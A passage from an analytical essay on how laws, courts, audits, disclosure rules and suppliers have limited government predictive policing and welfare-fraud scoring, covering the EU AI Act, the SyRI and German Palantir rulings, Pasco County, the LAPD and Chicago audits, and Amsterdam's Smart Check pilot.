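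Another example closely resembles Meritown. A city scores residents' trustworthiness, deducts points for too little volunteering or for putting rubbish out on the wrong day, and withdraws benefits from those who score badly. The Act covers only AI systems, however, and its definition excludes software that simply applies rules written by people. Meritown's own system might therefore escape the ban, because officials wrote its 389 rules. If a European city applied the same rules using a spreadsheet, privacy and discrimination law would still apply, but Article 5 might not.

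### Predicting crime from a profile

The other ban covers AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. According to the Act's preamble, such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car, and people should be judged on what they have done.

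The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime and that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

| Use of AI | Commission's view | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Prohibited | No fact links the person to a crime |
| Police rate children's risk of offending partly by the risk levels of siblings, friends and parents | Probably prohibited | The score depends on whom the child knows |
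| Police use number-plate records and crime maps to investigate two robbery suspects who joined online chats about buying guns | Lawful | The suspicion already rests on verifiable facts |
| A judge consults a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant | Lawful | The score supports the judge's own assessment |
| Police rank parts of a city by risk of burglary or knife crime | Outside the ban | The forecast is about places |
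| An authority predicts petty traffic offences or tax irregularities | Outside the ban | The offences are administrative |

The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". The Commission says that any additional information must be "real, substantial and meaningful", since otherwise an agency could avoid the ban by adding one token fact to a profile. But its example of the judge applies this requirement leniently. The tool in that example learned from the criminal histories, ages, incomes and employment of people in similar cases. There may be solid facts linking the defendant to the offence he is accused of, but they are much weaker evidence of whether he will commit another one. If the example is right, European courts could lawfully use a tool like COMPAS.

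The ban also does not cover predictions of who will become a victim, so it would not prohibit the Chicago model that predicts who will be shot. On paper, it would not prohibit the city's first list either, but a police force that searched the list for suspects, as Chicago's officers did, would find that use harder to defend.

Place-based prediction is lawful unless it is used to judge a person. If software rates a neighbourhood as dangerous and then raises a resident's score for living there, the Commission treats the system as person-based.

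The Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who runs it. A police force that predicts terrorism from people's nationality and marital status breaks the law, while an intelligence service could run the same model for national security without breaching the Act. The Court of Justice includes the prevention of terrorism in its definition of national security, so governments have some room to classify their uses as national security. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* calls the security exemptions a "cop out". The exemptions also cover searches for rare threats, which are the most likely to produce large numbers of false positives.

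The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban doesn't prohibit all crime prediction, and the Commission reads it the same way. The ban rules out the crudest kind of profiling but leaves most of the American and British tools for scoring offenders legal in principle.

### Two years of the European bans

The bans had no working enforcement for their first 18 months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities in May of that year. Most of the states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had so little experience of using it.

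The EU amended the Act in July 2026, adding bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, but left the rules on scoring and crime prediction unchanged (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Such fines are aimed at companies, but the Act lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine its own public bodies, which are the most likely to break the ban on crime prediction.

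The same amendments also delay the duties for "high-risk" systems, which matters more for governing by prediction. Tools that fall outside the crime ban, such as the judge's risk score, count as high-risk and must meet standards for data quality and human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027. Systems that public authorities are already using by then have until August 2030 to comply. A risk score with enough factual basis to fall outside the ban therefore does not have to meet the standards until the deadline that applies to it.

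The only public sign of enforcement so far seems to come from Denmark. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI, which covered telemarketing among other industries. The inspections can't have tested the ban on crime prediction, because the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis* assigns that ban to the Danish data protection authority.

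Police forces in continental Europe still use prediction. Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice* (June 2025) describes systems focused on places and on people in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Dutch police use a model called Threat to Life to search for signs of life-threatening acts, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands* (2026). Many of these systems may be legal. The bans may also have discouraged companies from offering some products without the public ever learning of it, but there is no public case yet of a government stopping or changing a system because of the bans.

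### SyRI and the right to a private life

A Dutch court had already stopped one European system without relying on any law on AI. The Dutch government used the system, SyRI, to link records from many agencies and produce reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A human rights organisation and six other parties sued. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled in their favour because the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

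Article 8 allows a government to intrude on privacy for a good enough reason, so the judges had to weigh the intrusion against the aim of fighting fraud. They found SyRI too opaque and its safeguards too weak, according to *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, an academic analysis of the case. The claimants therefore didn't have to prove that the risk reports were wrong, which would have been almost impossible without access to the model. Keeping a scoring method secret makes it harder to show that the method is inaccurate, but under this reasoning the secrecy itself counts against the agency.

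The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020). The ruling did not end welfare scoring in the Netherlands. Rotterdam kept using its own model until 2021, and Amsterdam later tried to build a new one. Parliament could also try again with a more open system and better safeguards, because the ruling was about one piece of legislation. It is unknown whether fewer Dutch families faced unfounded investigations as a result of the ruling.

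### What Germany's highest court allowed

Three years later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on software that searches police records for connections. Police in Hesse used such software from the American company Palantir under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, challenged both laws. It argued that the software turned people's data into leads, could make errors and might lead police to discriminate, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023).

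The Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional. It based its reasoning on "informational self-determination", a person's right to decide how others use their data. According to the headnotes to its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023*, automated analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose data the police process, even if the police already hold the data. Police files include victims and witnesses as well as suspects, so a search can affect thousands of people whom it never flags. The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how the police got the data, so using information from a bugged home needs a stronger justification than using a theft report.

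The judges said police could still use the technology, but only where there is an "identifiable danger", as DW reports in *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). Starting from a specific threat also raises the base rate, so a larger share of the flags will be correct.

Hamburg's provision became void immediately, but Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to rewrite its law and could keep the software if it did. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would create a legal basis for his state's new analysis system, VeRA. He noted that the court had found automated analysis possible in principle, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

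The ruling is best seen as a change to the rules for these systems. The court had set out to define limits, and Herrmann promised to follow them. Critics of police software can still fairly see the ruling as a defeat, since a third state could use the judgment against two others as instructions for building a system. No one can tell whether the ruling reduced harm unless German police publish how many people they investigated because of the software and how many of those had done nothing.

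### Pasco County gives up its list

In Florida, the Pasco County sheriff's office used a crude computer program to list people as likely offenders, and deputies went to their homes repeatedly. A deputy wrote in an email that the aim was to "get them to move away or go to prison", according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented four residents in a lawsuit. Only one of the four was on the list, and the others were parents of children on it.

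Deputies harassed Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, for three years, sometimes coming day after day to demand to know where he was. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that she also received $3,000 in fines for petty violations of local property rules. In a performance review, one deputy boasted that he had given a mother so many citations that she lost her home.

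The sheriff's office also marked schoolchildren as "at risk" if they got a single D grade in a semester, had three or four absences in a quarter, or had been the victim of a personal crime, according to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*.

The residents sued in 2021. In December 2024, just before a three-week trial, the sheriff admitted that the programme had repeatedly violated the Constitution and promised never to resume it (Wilson, 2024, *Case Closed*). His office paid the residents $105,000, but said in a statement that it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" and pointed out that a court had found its written policies constitutional (FOX 13 News, *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*).

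Of the three cases, Pasco is the clearest example of a state stopping a system, because the sheriff gave up both the programme and its purpose. But a settlement sets no precedent, so a sheriff in another county could start a similar list and keep it until someone sued. The programme's accuracy hardly mattered, because Deegan would have had a right not to be harassed even if her son had been a prolific burglar.

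### Why American courts rarely examine the prediction

Pasco County deputies visited the same families so often that a pattern was easy to prove. But when a prediction leads to a single roadside stop, a court will usually examine the stop and may never consider the prediction.

Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), American police have been able to stop someone briefly if specific facts give them "reasonable suspicion" of a crime. A hunch is not enough, but the standard is lower than the one for an arrest. Judges consider all the facts together, so in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) the Supreme Court upheld a Border Patrol stop in Arizona based on details that were each innocent on their own, such as a driver who slowed down and looked stiff. An algorithm's flag for an odd route can easily become one more such detail.

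The police also don't have to say how often such flags are right. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court said that reasonable suspicion requires considerably less than 51% accuracy, but it did not set a minimum. A hit rate of 20% might be enough, while 0.5% surely should not be. A judge can't tell which kind of system produced a flag if the agency keeps no figures or won't disclose them.

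Police often don't need the flag to justify a stop in court. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a real traffic violation may stop the car whatever his true motive. This is why the Border Patrol's tips to local police work so well.

Officers would be in a weaker legal position if they had to rely on a tip alone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), police frisked a teenager because an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. He had one, but the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the police had no reason to consider the caller reliable. A flag from software of unknown accuracy is similar, because police don't know whether it is reliable either.

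Lawsuits by drivers could force courts to examine the flag. Drivers may have the best chance if they challenge the time they were held after the officer had dealt with the traffic violation. *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) bars police from prolonging a stop without reasonable suspicion of another offense, so an officer who holds a driver for an hour may need to defend the tip. Its accuracy would then be relevant evidence, and the driver's lawyers could ask for the hit rate. Alek Schott's victory in September 2026 didn't reach the question of accuracy, because the jury found that the traffic violation had never happened.

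Drivers could also challenge the database in court. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records. If judges decided that months of licence-plate records reveal as much, the Border Patrol might need a warrant before analysing a person's travel. That would bring American law closer to the German view that the search itself needs a justification. The argument is weaker for plates than for phones because cameras record a car only when it passes them, while a phone goes nearly everywhere with its owner.

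### City bans and Britain

By 2021, New Orleans and Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, had banned predictive policing after critics said it reinforced racist patterns, according to The Star's *Pushback against AI policing in Europe heats up over racism fears* (2021). A city council can act quickly, without waiting for someone who has been harmed to bring a case. But a city ban binds only the city's own police, so a county deputy or a Border Patrol agent can still act on a prediction on the same streets.

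City councils also have to define what they are banning. A narrow definition might cover PredPol's boxes but miss forecasts built into larger police software packages, while a broad one could forbid an analyst from mapping last year's burglaries. It is hard to credit bans with PredPol's decline, since cities without bans dropped it too. Neither Santa Cruz nor New Orleans seems to have produced a study of whether its residents faced fewer unjustified stops after its ban.

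Congress has done less. In January 2024, seven members asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing until the department could ensure that police would not use it in discriminatory ways (Thomas, 2024, *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*). In February, for the third Congress in a row, Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill on testing the algorithms used in criminal justice, but it had not passed by October.

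Britain has no ban on predictive policing and, having left the EU, is not bound by the AI Act. Seventeen civil society groups called for a ban in June 2024 and Amnesty followed in 2025, but the government has since funded its national crime map. Britain is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its residents can rely on Article 8, the basis of the Dutch ruling against SyRI. A British judge would not have to follow a Dutch district court, but could find its reasoning about secrecy persuasive, particularly for a system that scores individuals using data from social services.

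All these safeguards depend on judges or regulators who can order the state to stop and expect it to obey. Officials in Xinjiang already ignored the constitutional rule on approving arrests, so copying Article 5 into Chinese law would not have helped the people on the Aksu list unless a court had been free to enforce it.

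## Audits, human review, disclosure and supplier limits

Few predictive systems come before a judge. Those best placed to stop a harmful one are usually auditors, the officials who act on its output, journalists who find out about it, and the companies that sell it. They have more often ended or changed systems than reduced measured harm.

### The Los Angeles audit

Operation LASER combined a list of "chronic offenders" with a map of zones for extra patrols. In July 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the police, held a special meeting on such programmes. Campaigners crowded a hearing in August, according to Courthouse News, and the commissioners ordered an audit. The department suspended the offender list that month, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program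 touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published the audit that March as *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points, but in five of the eight areas the auditors visited, analysts chose people based on informal referrals from officers, and two areas ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime.

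The auditors could not work out how much harm the list had done. For about half of the database entries, including most arrests and stops, they could not tell whether the programme had prompted the activity. When officers tried to check on or contact someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time.

The zones were also hard to judge. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside them and 4% outside, and they did better than their surroundings in only seven of 13 areas. Up to a third of the recorded patrol time came from cars parked at police buildings inside the zones.

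The inspector general recommended tighter selection, central oversight and better data, but not closing LASER. The department ended the program in April 2019, the day after commissioners questioned it in public. The audit therefore probably helped to end the zones, but it can't have caused the suspension of the offender list, which happened seven months before the audit was published.

Los Angeles kept using PredPol for another year. The same auditors found that 74% of police visits to its boxes lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving through. The department changed the programme in October 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), and dropped it in April 2020. The police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, while the campaigner Hamid Khan told BuzzFeed News that organising by residents had ended the programme. The software had been free when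 the auditors looked at it, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes the chief as expecting costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Both explanations could be partly right, since a department that has to cut spending will find it easier to drop a programme with critics and no proven benefit.

### Who closed Chicago's list

The Chicago police told the city's Office of Inspector General in August 2019 that they planned to close the Strategic Subject List programme. Its federal grant ended on 30 September, the police shut the models down on 1 November, and the inspector general published the findings in January 2020. These dates make doubtful Thomas's claim that Chicago ended the list after the inspector general raised concerns about whether it worked.

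The simplest explanation for the programme's end is that its federal funding ran out. It had relied on $3.8 million in grants, and as late as January 2019 the department had no plan for continuing without them. In August the department still did not have a copy of the model from the university that built it. The review was under way by April 2019, so it may also have had some influence before it was published.

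The review was still useful. The inspector general found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the model, and that every sworn officer could see the scores. The county sheriff's office had also been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, although senior staff said no outside agency had access. The inspector general therefore told the police to delete old scores and make sure other agencies could no longer see them. Otherwise, a score could keep affecting people after the programme had closed.

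Some police forces stopped using prediction because officers did not find it useful. In *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020), a captain in San Pablo, California, says that PredPol pointed officers to places they already knew about. Lipton's news organisation, MuckRock, requested records from more than 50 agencies that had used the software, and none of those that replied could supply a study validating it. According to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, Hagerstown, Maryland, did commission a study, and cancelled its $15,000-a-year service in 2018 after learning that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the predictions.

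| System | Ended | Best-supported cause | Other likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER offender list | August 2018 | Protest | Prospect of an audit |
| LASER zones | April 2019 | Audit and protest | – |
| Chicago's list | November 2019 | End of grant | Audit in progress |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | April 2020 | Budget | Audit and protest |
| PredPol in San Pablo | July 2015 | Disuse | – |
| Hagerstown's software | 2018 | The department's own study | – |

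The effects of protest and auditing are hard to separate in Los Angeles because campaigners demanded the audit. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model after warnings from its own auditors, which is a clearer success for auditing.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From the start, Amsterdam tried to build fairness into Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes precautions that few governments have matched. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Staff could see how it reached each score. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and consulted outside experts.

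The city then had to decide what a fair model would be. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
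| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model flagged so many more non-Dutch applicants that they were more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Caseworkers decided which applications deserved investigation, so their biases may account for part of the difference. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't produce equal results for both on every measure. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can involve bank statements and home visits.

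When the city tried the first model on real applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. The developers corrected this by giving less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more weight to cases of those who hadn't, and doing the reverse for Western applicants. The gap nearly disappeared in tests, so in 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications.

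| Who chose the cases | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model in tests | Almost equal | Men |
| Corrected model in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The bias had reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable, describing better performance, fewer false positives and an inconclusive test for bias.

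The performance problem probably arose because the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because there were so few applications.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

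Testing worked in that Amsterdam found a problem and stopped before the system spread. It is much less clear that applicants benefited. The city returned to caseworkers whose choices, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Officials often respond to concerns about a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that require or recommend such review. Green argues that they rest on the untested assumption that reviewers can tell when an algorithm is wrong. If reviewers can't, the requirement makes a bad system look safe and lets the agency blame a junior official for the system's mistakes.

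Experiments give Green a good deal of support. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted what defendants would do. Those who saw an algorithm's advice were more accurate than those who did not, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and White defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. In another experiment in the review, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases.

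People don't always defer to a machine, but they may defer and object in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. Judges override risk scores too, but Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race, age and job helped to predict when they did. An override rate is therefore poor evidence that review works, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the right cases.

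Reviewers also need to see the errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. An official who checks only flagged cases may catch false positives but will never notice false negatives.

The best contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial in an American child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examines 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers had to decide, usually within minutes, whether to investigate a report about a child. In a randomly chosen subset of cases, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care. The workers did not have to follow the score.

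Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The agency investigated no more families than before, and did not simply investigate those with high scores. The workers' notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The workers also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

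This is strong evidence because the researchers measured injuries using hospital records, which the agency did not control. They also estimate that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone, but the evidence for this is weaker because the algorithm was not the sole decision-maker for any group of children.

The result is consistent with Green's argument. Before agencies adopt a system, he wants them to prove that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of review works, and then to get public approval. The trial showed that the algorithm improved decisions at one agency. Its workers had information the model lacked, and they discussed each case in a group. A deputy who gets a tip about a car from a federal agent usually has neither advantage, so requiring a human to decide would protect the driver much less.

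### What disclosure reveals

Public registers of algorithms are supposed to let citizens find out which systems affect them. *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, lists the model's data and the steps of human review. For years, Chicago's residents knew less than that about their city's list. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still claims that the model selects cases better than caseworkers do and treats groups more equally. It marks the system as out of use but doesn't give the pilot's results.

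Jorgensen and colleagues report that only two police records had appeared in Britain's register as of 2025, because police forces do not have to take part. Amnesty counted at least 33 forces that had used crime prediction.

Much of what the public knows has come from lawsuits and information requests rather than from these channels. Chicago released a version of its list in 2017 only after the Sun-Times sued, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A court had to order New York's police to produce records on their predictive tools, according to KQED. Campaigners used information requests to uncover Britain's homicide prediction project and the error rate of its housing benefit checks. Reporters at Lighthouse learned from Rotterdam that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and from France's benefits agency that it had never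 audited its model for bias. Such requests can take years, and they succeed only if an agency or a court honours the law.

An impact assessment is meant to identify problems before a system starts, but the agency that wants the system usually writes it. London's Metropolitan Police prepared one for a pilot of Foundry, Palantir's data software. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) identifies gaps in the assessment's coverage of surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. Giving outsiders something specific to criticise was a modest benefit, but it does not show that the assessment made the pilot safer.

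Advisory committees can ask more awkward questions, but their advice is not binding. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included people on benefits, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables from Smart Check. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway. In Britain, chief constables can likewise reject advice from police ethics committees, such as the one in the West Midlands.

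People who give such advice sometimes support the use of technology. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to discuss 13 uses of AI. All four groups that assessed individual risk prediction rejected it, while all three that assessed hot-spot mapping would allow it with rigorous checks.

Local surveillance ordinances in several American cities go further by requiring police to get the elected council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. New Orleans banned predictive policing by ordinance in December 2020, and Oakland's council voted for a ban the next month, according to NACDL. Amsterdam's councillors, by contrast, heard about Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start. An early vote is valuable because the council can refuse before the city has spent its money, but there seems to be no good study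 of whether these ordinances reduce wrongful stops or investigations.

### When a supplier refuses

A company can also limit how customers use its products. In February 2026 the US Defense Department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and its rival OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

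The dispute was partly about the word "lawful". American agencies have bought location data from brokers without a warrant, so a contract that allows every lawful use could let an agency use an AI model to analyse the movements of people whom nobody suspects. A company that refuses such uses can provide the missing limit for a while, but it cannot easily check what a customer does on a classified network, and it can change its policy.

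A supplier's refusal achieves less when a substitute is cheap. In the earlier example of reviewing students' posts, software was such a small part of the cost that the agency could pay a second supplier many times the price and still keep nearly all the savings, though it would lose some time and perhaps some accuracy. The refusal might matter more by making the request public, which would give citizens a chance to object.

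Suppliers have more power when they control the records. Flock Safety, whose plate-reader data the Border Patrol had searched, paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in August 2025 after criticism. An agency can't recreate Flock's records of past journeys as easily as it can download another language model. Even so, other companies sell plate data, and a local officer with access to Flock's network can run a search for a federal agent. The deputy who stopped Alek Schott was already in a WhatsApp group with federal agents, so for a pause to work, the company would also have to control and audit the searches local police run for federal agents.
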